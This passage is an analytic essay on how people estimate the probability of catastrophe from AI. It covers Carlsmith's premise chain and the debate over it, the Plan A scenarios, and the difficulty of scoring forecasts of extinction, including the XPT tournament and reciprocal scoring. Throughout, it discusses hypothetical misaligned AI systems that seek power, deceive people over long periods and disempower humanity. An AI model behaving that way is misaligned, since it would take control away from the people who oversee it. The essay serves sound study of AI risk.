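In the discussion of his draft, Carlsmith responded to the criticism that he had left out other routes to catastrophe. He argued that almost any version of this catastrophe requires steps 4, 5 and 6, but that it could happen without step 2 or step 3. For example, somebody could build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial reason, or deploy one by accident. He doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk.

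If that is right, adding the missing routes would at most double his 5% to 10%, so they can't explain Soares's 77%. Most of the gap comes from how likely each man thinks the later steps are once the earlier ones have happened. Calling disaster "conjunctive" (everything must go wrong) or "disjunctive" (any one failure is enough) doesn't resolve that disagreement, because a writer can describe the same beliefs in either form.

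Another critic arrived at a much lower number by listing ways to survive. When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog wrote a long review disputing its near-certainty of extinction. He listed five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the others had failed:

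- people never build superintelligent agents (10%);
- ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them (70%);
- researchers find a better way to align them (70%);
- a near miss leads people to shut the technology down (60%);
- the AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

All five have to fail, so the probability of disaster is

90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% ≈ 2.6%

He thought this was terrifying, though he considered himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject. His total leaves out the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, which he put at about 8%.

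One critic replied to the review by accusing him of committing the multiple-stage fallacy anyway. He had said that each figure was conditional, but the critic argued that this didn't guarantee he had adjusted them enough. The objection seems to apply most to the second and third items. If ordinary training has failed to align superintelligent agents, alignment is probably harder than he expected, yet he gave researchers the same 70% chance of solving it by other means. Reducing that chance to 40%, and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 30%, would raise his overall estimate from 2.6% to 9%. These lower figures are no better supported than his own, but they are not extreme.

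He reported the result to a decimal place but was less sure of it than that precision implies. He listed his own possible overconfidence among his main doubts, and didn't think a p(doom) nearer 30% was totally insane.

### Making your own guess

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, explained in a 2023 talk how to produce such an estimate without relying on anyone else's. She recommended making a guess before looking at other people's, or at least keeping the two apart, because otherwise many people may repeat one another while appearing to agree independently. She also thought that people find it easier to care about a problem, and to see what they could do about it, once they have worked out for themselves why it is a problem.

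The steps in her chain are quantities, whereas Carlsmith's are events that may or may not happen. She treated useful thinking as a resource, like petrol, that people and AI systems can use to pursue their goals. AI could produce far more of it than all humans do now. She wanted to know how much of this new thinking would go towards futures humans would consider bad, and how much towards good ones.

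To find out, a person has to guess how much of the new thinking will happen inside AI agents (systems that pursue goals of their own) and how much inside tools such as a calculator or a map. Grace supposed that agents could spend half of their own thinking on their own goals, because they would have to do useful work for people with the rest. She also supposed that they would gain control of 20% of the thinking done by tools. She was unsure how common agents would be. If they did half of all AI thinking, the share they controlled would be

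50% × 50% + 50% × 20% = 35%

The next guess is how many of the agents' goals are bad. Grace didn't accept the common argument that the goals would almost certainly be bad because there are so many possible ones. She pointed out that there are also countless ways to arrange metal, and people still manage to make cars. The final step is to compare the share of thinking that goes towards bad futures with the share that goes towards good ones, since humans don't spend all their thinking on improving the long-term future either.

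This method has an advantage over a list of events. Step 2 of Carlsmith's chain has to be either true or false, while Grace could allow for a world in which some AI systems are agents and many aren't. But she described her 50% and 20% as guesses and discussed them only briefly. Her method also requires an extra judgement at the end, because putting more effort into bad futures than good ones doesn't necessarily lead to a bad future.

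### Using the steps without trusting the total

The product of a long chain of probabilities is too sensitive to serve as a measurement, as Carlsmith's own range of 1–40% shows. The probabilities for individual steps are still useful, and the best example is his exchange with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI.

Aschenbrenner's total was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. They gave the same figures for steps 2, 3 and 4, including the step on how hard alignment would be. They differed on how soon APS systems would be possible (Aschenbrenner's 25% against Carlsmith's 65%), on whether the damage would lead to a permanent loss of power (20% against 40%), and on whether that loss would be a catastrophe (50% against 95%).

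They argued mostly about step 5. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected a dangerous AI to appear in a world already full of other capable AI systems, companies and armies that would keep it in check. He noted that Amazon has its own goals and a great deal of power, but society more or less manages to control it.

Carlsmith replied that no single AI system would have to defeat all the others. Humans have left chimpanzees with very little say in what happens to the world, even though no single human has taken it over. If nobody has worked out how to align these systems, the ones people build to defend themselves will be misaligned too. Humans might keep up for a while by using simpler tools or controlling the supply of computer chips, but he thought this would be a temporary fix if it worked at all. He suspected this was the main source of their disagreement.

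Aschenbrenner also said his estimate could change substantially depending on whether many AI systems would deceive people in similar ways over a long period, and whether AI abilities might improve very suddenly. Researchers can investigate both questions.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking (2023)* also uses the premises this way, matching them to narrower claims, such as the claim that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. People can look for evidence on a claim like this without first agreeing on the overall risk.

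A chain also lets readers replace the figures they disagree with. Someone who considers the first two steps certain can set both to 100%, keep the rest of Carlsmith's numbers, and get 10%. Readers can't do this with a revised estimate that gives only a new total. Carlsmith's note of May 2022 gave no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which steps he had changed his mind about.

Steps 4 and 5 also include an unstated guess about how companies and governments will respond to the first serious accidents. A government choosing its response needs to know how each option would change the risk, and some researchers have tried to estimate this directly.

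## Estimates that depend on what people do

A person can have a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to be careful. One critic of the phrase, writing on LessWrong in 2026, had met people who thought that charging ahead would obviously be extremely dangerous, but that humanity wasn't stupid enough to do it and would slow down as superintelligence got closer. Anyone who heard only their number would conclude that there was no need to slow down, the opposite of what they believed.

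Every overall estimate contains a guess about what people will do. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky said that instead of p(doom), people should want "action-conditional doom", the probability of catastrophe given a particular course of action. The difference can be large. For example, Christiano's 15% estimate for takeover by human-built AI would have been about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

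### Adding up the risk over policies

Suppose humanity will follow exactly one of several policies, where a policy is whatever people end up doing, even if no government ever chose it. The overall probability is then the sum, over all the policies, of the chance that people follow each one times the risk if they do:

P(catastrophe) = P(policy 1) × P(catastrophe | policy 1) + P(policy 2) × P(catastrophe | policy 2) + …

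Take just two policies, slowing down and racing, and two imaginary people, Ingrid and Omar, who both report a p(doom) of 20%.

| | Ingrid | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people slow down | 80% | 20% |
| Risk if they slow down | 5% | 16% |
| Risk if they race | 80% | 21% |
| Overall risk | 80% × 5% + 20% × 80% = 20% | 20% × 16% + 80% × 21% ≈ 20% |

Ingrid thinks slowing down instead of racing would cut the risk by 75 percentage points, and Omar thinks it would cut it by 5. If slowing down meant giving up a decade of medical progress, Omar might reasonably oppose it, while Ingrid would think it was well worth doing.

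Now suppose governments start negotiating and Ingrid becomes 98% sure they will slow down. Her overall estimate falls to 98% × 5% + 2% × 80%, or 6.5%, although she thinks racing is as dangerous as ever. If the governments heard "6.5%" and decided they didn't need an agreement, they would be choosing to race, which she thinks has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe.

Even the separate figures need care, because P(catastrophe | policy) describes the worlds in which people follow the policy, and those worlds may be unusual in other ways. If governments would only agree to slow down after a frightening accident, AI may be especially hard to control in the worlds where they agree. If only very competent governments could reach an agreement, slowing down would look safer than it would be under ordinary governments. Someone advising a government needs to know what the policy would do in the world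 as it is now.

### Plans A to S

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt sorted responses to misaligned AI by how much political will they would need. He later helped write AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed scenario by a group that includes Kokotajlo. It also gives its plans letters, though they don't correspond exactly to Greenblatt's earlier ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarised the five options:

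- **Plan A:** the US and China make a deal to slow down.
- **Plan B:** the US fights China, sabotaging rival projects to gain time.
- **Plan C:** the leader in the race uses up its lead to be more careful.
- **Plan D:** everyone races to superintelligence.
- **Plan S:** people shut the whole thing down.

The scenario follows Plan A, under which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and its authors give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

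Plan A therefore contributes at most 20% × 15%, or 3 percentage points, to the overall risk. Kokotajlo also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on humans under current conditions. As a rough illustration, suppose that every future without Plan A has a 50% risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is then about 48% if Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, and 43% if it has a 20% chance. Quadrupling the chance of a deal lowers the overall risk by only about 5 percentage points, even though the deal itself would lower the risk from 50% to 15%. The real calculation would be more complicated, because some of the other plans may be safer than racing, and losing control of AI might not always end in total catastrophe.

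The formula also helps sort criticisms of Plan A by the term they dispute. Some critics dispute P(Plan A). They think the US and China will never make such a deal, because China might refuse one that keeps it permanently behind and the US might refuse one that doesn't. Soares disputes P(catastrophe | Plan A). He called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he expects that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the most useful thing Plan A could do is produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Other critics don't expect superintelligence any time soon, so they think the risk is low even without a plan. These critics might all call Plan A a bad idea, but it would take very different evidence to change each of their minds.

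Greenblatt said that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. An unlikely policy can be worth a lot of effort if it would reduce the risk enough.

A low conditional estimate can mislead people just as a low total can. One safety researcher described a plan for AI developers in very bad circumstances, then had to explain that he considered the plan unacceptable, even if it was much better than the alternatives. He had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of takeover is, partly because his own estimate used to be much higher and partly because he spent so much time arguing with people who still had much higher estimates.

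### Present techniques and future ones

Few people have a separate estimate ready for each of five plans. The contributor who reproduced Yudkowsky's thread suggested a simpler split, into the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" and the probability all things considered. The first depends mostly on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, while the second also depends on how competently people will go about it. The contributor hoped that separating them would make p(doom) more of a prediction and less a measure of someone's mood.

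Another user replied that researchers will have different techniques by the time anyone builds superintelligence, and that much of the disagreement is about whether those will be good enough. For someone who expects a lot of progress, the first figure could be far higher than the real risk. The user didn't object to asking about hypothetical situations, but expected people to quote the answer and others to mistake it for a forecast of where the world is heading.

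Both are right, and people can most easily avoid the misunderstanding by always giving the two figures together. Even then, the gap between the figures is hard to interpret. Someone who says 70% for present techniques and 25% overall might expect researchers to invent better methods, or governments to delay superintelligence until they do. A government deciding whether to intervene would want to know which, because someone who expects better methods might tell it to leave researchers alone, while someone who expects a delay is assuming it will act.

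### Asking for a policy instead of a number

Yudkowsky suggested replacing the probability with the question "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" People who see no danger can answer "nothing".

One LessWrong user's view of what governments should do depends on how expensive AGI turns out to be, which a single percentage would not show. If AGI requires systems several orders of magnitude larger than today's, the user would want a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between the US and China. If somebody could build it for less than $50 million using ideas that fit into a few papers, the user suggests that no policy may be enough.

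Talking about policies can also settle stalled arguments. Another user had been arguing with someone about the value of free speech without making progress. When the user described the specific mechanisms they wanted on social media, the two quickly agreed on what to do.

One problem with the question is that it doesn't specify who would make the policy. It could be a UN treaty, a rule made by American regulators, or a plan that the leaders of the top AI companies all somehow adopt. These differ enormously in how much they could achieve and how likely they are. A person who answers "stop building larger models" might be thinking of one company or the whole world.

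The question is also framed as if a policy either prevents extinction or doesn't. Every policy leaves some risk, and the question sets no threshold, such as 10% or 1%, for how much is acceptable. One defender of the question found this objection too fussy. If someone asks what it would take to fix a door, "replace the broken hinge" is a good answer, and nobody demands the probability that it will work. The critic replied that doors are much easier than the future, and that in 1920 it would have been more useful to ask which policies best supported peace, and how, than to ask for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France in the next fifty years.

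The word "necessary" adds to the problem. If any one of thirteen different policies would work, none of them is necessary, so strictly speaking the question has no answer unless someone counts all thirteen as one policy. Asking for *a* sufficient policy avoids this.

Readers suggested several definitions of "prevent". Under one, a policy prevents catastrophe if it brings the risk from AI down to about the background risk of nuclear war. Under another, it does so if AI is no longer the world's most urgent problem afterward. The first definition is a good fix, but it brings probabilities back, because checking whether a policy gets the risk below a threshold requires estimating P(catastrophe | policy). With the improved question, people choose an acceptable risk and find a policy that achieves it, whereas with p(doom) they guess which policy will be adopted and report the risk.

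The question is also harder to answer, because most people who follow the subject already have a rough idea of how likely they think doom is, but few have worked out the terms of a treaty.

### Whether forecasts encourage fatalism

The critic who had met the people with low estimates thought that p(doom) hides their assumptions and also encourages people to behave like spectators. A stranger might sensibly estimate the probability that you will say "Zimbabwe" out loud in the next minute, but you can simply decide whether to say it. On this view, asking for the probability of doom makes the future sound like a match between other teams, so there seems to be no reason to act whether the number is high or low.

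Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a man tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years, she may wonder how committed he is and answer with 14%, which worries him. They would do better to talk about what might go wrong, or ask each other whether they want to stay married. Similarly, when the head of a company or a country says that rivals will never slow down, the rivals may conclude that the speaker doesn't intend to slow down either.

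Several readers pointed out that a forecast can already account for the forecaster's own choices. For example, a person typing alone can reasonably believe they almost certainly won't say "Zimbabwe". Another reader compared p(doom) to asking during a war whether your side looks likely to win. The answer depends on what people do, but it is still worth knowing because a country that is losing may need to change its plans. The critic accepted that people can put probabilities on things they control, and worried mainly that they forget they have that control.

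In the other reply, a reader guessed that making the best rather than the worst possible choices for the rest of their life would change the probability of doom by less than 0.01 percentage points. They agreed that international action would reduce the risk a lot, but doubted that they could do much to bring it about. If they are right, their p(doom) is almost the same whether it assumes they will work hard or do nothing.

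This is a good answer for most individuals, and it keeps the overall estimate meaningful, but it doesn't show that their choices are unimportant. If doom means the death of all eight billion people, 0.01 percentage points is 800,000 expected deaths, and a hundredth of that is 8,000. The answer fails for a president or the head of a leading AI company, whose choices might change the probability of doom by whole percentage points. When such people give an overall estimate, they are partly predicting their own choices, so it is fair to ask what they assumed they would do.

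The critic and some sympathetic readers argued that individuals should think of themselves as part of a group, as voters do. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but people who think alike tend to act alike, and together they can decide one. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that many people's decisions are linked closely enough for this to matter.

Both sides relied on anecdotes to argue about whether hearing a p(doom) makes people give up. One forecaster reported that when their own estimate rose from 70% to 80%, they thought harder about whether they were doing the most useful work they could. When it fell to 60%, they felt more confident that their work could help. *In partial defence of p(doom)* treats a high number as the start of a conversation about action. If an employee of a leading AI company says 80%, the discussion can skip whether the danger is real and turn to what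 someone in that job should do. Neither example looks like fatalism, but both involve people who already think about AI risk a great deal. A member of the public who hears "80%" on the news may react differently.

The argument about cooperation is stronger because it depends only on each side expecting the other to refuse, not on anyone feeling hopeless. When people claimed that America and China would never accept Plan A, thezvi replied "Not with that attitude" and pointed out that the COVID-19 lockdowns and huge cash payments would have sounded absurd shortly before they happened. But if China insists on equality and the US insists on staying ahead, they may fail to agree even if both are optimistic about a deal.

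Buterin proposed a way for people to cooperate without first agreeing on the risk. They could choose a set of warning signs now, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and promise to take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them appeared by a certain date. Both those who expect AI to be manageable and those who are worried could accept, because each group expects to be proved right about whether the signs will appear. thezvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep the promise, since people have ignored supposed red lines before.

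Estimates for each policy are much harder to test than a forecast of whether unemployment will pass 25%, because humanity will follow only one course and nobody will see what would have happened under the others.

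## Why forecasters say the number cannot be scored

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow can be scored tomorrow night, but if she gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, she can be scored only if it doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to score her.

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. Suppose Hana puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and Piet puts it at 1%.

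| | Hana (10%) | Piet (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Everyone dies | 0.81, but nobody can award it | 0.98, but nobody can award it |

Suppose Hana gives a higher probability of extinction than Piet. Their forecasts can be compared only if humanity survives, and in that case Piet scores better, though somebody who said 0% would beat them both. Rain forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, but only because both wet and dry days count. If Hana cared only about her score, she should say 0% even if she thought extinction was more likely than not.

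Piet's win would also be poor evidence that he had better judgement. Suppose an observer initially thinks Hana and Piet are equally likely to be right. Survival is 90% likely if Hana is right and 99% likely if Piet is, so if humanity survives, the observer's confidence in Hana falls only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%. The observer would have to wait until 2100 to learn this. Tournaments normally get around the problem by asking many questions, but whether AI causes extinction by 2100 is a single question.

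A p(doom) with no stated outcome or date cannot be entered in this table. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced superforecasters, deals with vague predictions by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Tim Harford, in a Financial Times column published soon after Hubinger's estimate made news in September 2026, called the waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

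### No past cases and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. They considered three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, though for car insurance the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. Tetlock has argued that even events that look unique can have a reference class. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but forecasters could compare its situation with other failed negotiations or with countries that had left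 international agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

With a good theory, forecasters can estimate a risk that has no recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. AI risk, however, depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and nobody has a theory that can predict either.

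Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities based only on a forecaster's own judgement "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't think judgement is a separate source of knowledge, because intuition still has to come from past cases or from some theory. In their view, calling the estimate subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it.

They object to governments using estimates of existential risk to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, because they think a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they could reasonably accept. They have no objection in principle to giving unique events a probability, or to researchers studying forecasts of AI risk and companies using them. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful. When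 they reposted the essay in 2026, they wrote in a new introduction that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024, but that they didn't believe forecasters meant to mislead anyone.

### Can a good record stand in for an explanation?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record reveals very little about their estimates of rare events, though people often trust such a record when the forecaster can't explain a number. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability for every question they answer, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%. He would therefore report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% confident that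 F would score better than G.

The number is so large because G's mistake affects only 1% of his answers and worsens his expected score on those by an average of about 0.00003. Across all his answers, the average difference is 0.0000003, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3.

This doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that such mistakes are undetectable, because F and G answer different questions, few of which are about rare events. A tournament could ask G only about rare events. If he gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and his forecasts were right, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none did happen, the organisers would have good reason to suspect his forecasts after a few hundred questions instead of a trillion. They would still need a reason to think that skill at forecasting rare floods and bank failures extends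 to forecasting extinction from AI, so the missing reference class would remain a problem.

Another common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, has the opposite effect from the one shown in the table of Hana and Piet. It depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who gives 0% to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. No one could apply that penalty after human extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the asymmetry encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range.

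Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% gets her best expected score by reporting the average, about 3.4%. They suggest that the middle value, 0.1%, might better match what people mean by her true belief. But 3.4% is also the probability she should use to bet on the event, so the scoring rule hasn't made her exaggerate in this example.

### Why some forecasters give numbers anyway

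One forecaster, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everyone who argues about policy makes forecasts, and that Narayanan and Kapoor made one themselves when they called the risk possibly "negligible". She also defended estimates for events without an obvious reference class. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, two days after a news site published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

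This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unique events can't have useful probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that. People forecasting the invasion could watch troops gather, and they found out within weeks whether they were right. There is no comparable evidence for forecasting extinction, and a rising estimate could reflect a change of mood as easily as new information.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, has a more modest defence. He told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that politicians already discuss these risks as if they were large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think they are. Published estimates give people something definite to disagree with. He compared them with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the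 1960s. Inflation forecasters do find out how accurate they were, and Karger admitted that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". But his defence requires only that people know who gave the figures and what the question was, not that the figures are accurate.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty also counts against their own position. They had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a claim about an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their answer, in effect, is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a good principle for a democracy, but someone who accepts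 everything they say about probabilities could still reject it and think that companies should have to show their technology is safe.

### Marking forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed recruiting people with strong records, dividing them into separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

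They used an example to explain why rewarding matching answers might lead people towards the truth. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Each could write 0 without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million after careful work. Any of these answers would win if everybody chose it, so they could all be lazy and still collect the prize. But if Anna always does the careful work and the others know that someone will, Bob and Charlie have to do it too, since no other answer can match hers.

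Karger and colleagues listed several ways this could go wrong. Forecasters might expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias, make little effort, or cheat by contacting a friend in the other group. They might also ignore something they know if they doubt that the others know it. Large groups help with this last problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

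In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 members of the public answered ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. One group could win money for a good Brier score, a second for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were almost equally accurate. The median person's error was 0.53 standard deviations below the lottery group's average with Brier scoring, 0.52 with reciprocal scoring and 0.34 with the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring on a second measure, which took account of the whole range each person gave.

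The result is encouraging but doesn't extend to forecasts of extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the people in this experiment were predicting the answers of a panel of known experts rather than one another's. In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted one another's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Nobody could observe the deaths under policies the government didn't adopt, so that study mainly showed how to run such a contest.

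In the first study, anyone who looked up the oil price moved closer both to the right answer and to what a sensible superforecaster would say. The method works only if those two go together. Karger and colleagues assume they do in their mathematical model, which gives each forecaster a separate, unbiased clue about the truth. If all the clues share an error, perhaps because everyone has read the same few essays, the forecasters can agree perfectly and win their prizes even though they are all wrong.

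Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. Her best answer is a weighted average:

forecast = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π)

If a forecaster believes the risk is 8%, expects the others to say 2%, and gives matching them three times as much weight as reporting her own belief, she should report (8% + 3 × 2%)/4, or 3.5%. In Karger and colleagues' model, the incentive to match doesn't distort her report, because her clue about the risk is also her best guess at what the others will say. But on a question that people have argued about in public for years, she may know that the others disagree with her.

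Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the published median from the last tournament could serve as a Schelling point just as well, and looking it up is much easier than working out an accurate answer.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their answers. For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organisers planned to score the forecasts against what happened. For later dates, participants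 gave their own estimate and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their score depended on those two predictions. The organisers also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

Two outcomes mattered most. A catastrophe meant that at least 10% of the world's population died within five years, and extinction allowed for up to 5,000 survivors. The median estimates were:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
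|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the last row are those who specialised in AI. People easily mix up the last two rows, and even Karger, speaking from memory in the 2024 interview, gave 6% and 1% as the estimates for AI alone. The medians also don't show how widely the estimates varied. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

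The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that the two groups failed to converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* said that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Some participants blamed the format. One wrote in the comments on the announcement that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. Another had never seen a written comment thread change anyone's mind on a subject this complicated. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggests that people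 may also look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth at this skill put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats this as a reason to take the lower figures more seriously, because people who can predict their opponents' answers plausibly understand the opposing arguments best.

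Another possible explanation is that people assume others think roughly as they do. If the median forecast is 1%, someone who believes 0.1% would then miss it by 0.9 percentage points, while someone who believes 30% would miss it by 29. Because no forecast can go below 0%, the worst predictors of the median would nearly all be the most worried people, whether or not they are right about the risk. This fits the tournament, where Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting one another, because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

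The answers may also depend on who took part and how the organisers asked. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading threat to humanity. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but nobody had tested them. If the wording changed their answers by a hundredth as much, the effect would still be larger than the disagreement between the two groups.

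### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

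| What AI systems achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

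Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Narayanan and Kapoor, who were otherwise sceptical of both groups, had written in their essay that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The first results weaken that claim, because they give no reason to prefer the superforecasters, and the experts did somewhat better on AI progress.

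The four AI results don't show that the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk are also too low. The institute checked whether the people with the most accurate short-term forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy so far doesn't favour either side. The four results are also less evidence than they seem, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. And a person can be wrong about the speed of AI progress without being wrong about its danger. Some participants also answered a survey after the tournament. The superforecasters among them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament, and put it at 1% when asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The experts gave 2% and 6%, so a sixfold difference remained under that assumption.

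### Which problems a better question would solve

Hubinger's estimate, a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, specifies an outcome and a deadline. The complaint that nobody knows what "doom" means therefore doesn't apply to it, or to Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 and the XPT's estimates for 2100. But if humans did go extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

Asking about a smaller disaster solves that problem. If a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, survivors could score Hana's forecast at 0.81 and Piet's at 0.98, and 0% would no longer be the safe answer. After an AI takeover, people could score the forecasts only if the AI systems let them.

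Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that extends this idea to much smaller losses. Harford described it in his column. AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a thousand lives or £1 billion up to the death of 10% of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, because people can observe the smaller ones. That works for asteroids, where small and large impacts follow the same physics. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that it works for AI. A trend fitted to the few deaths so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems and not the future ones that people fear.

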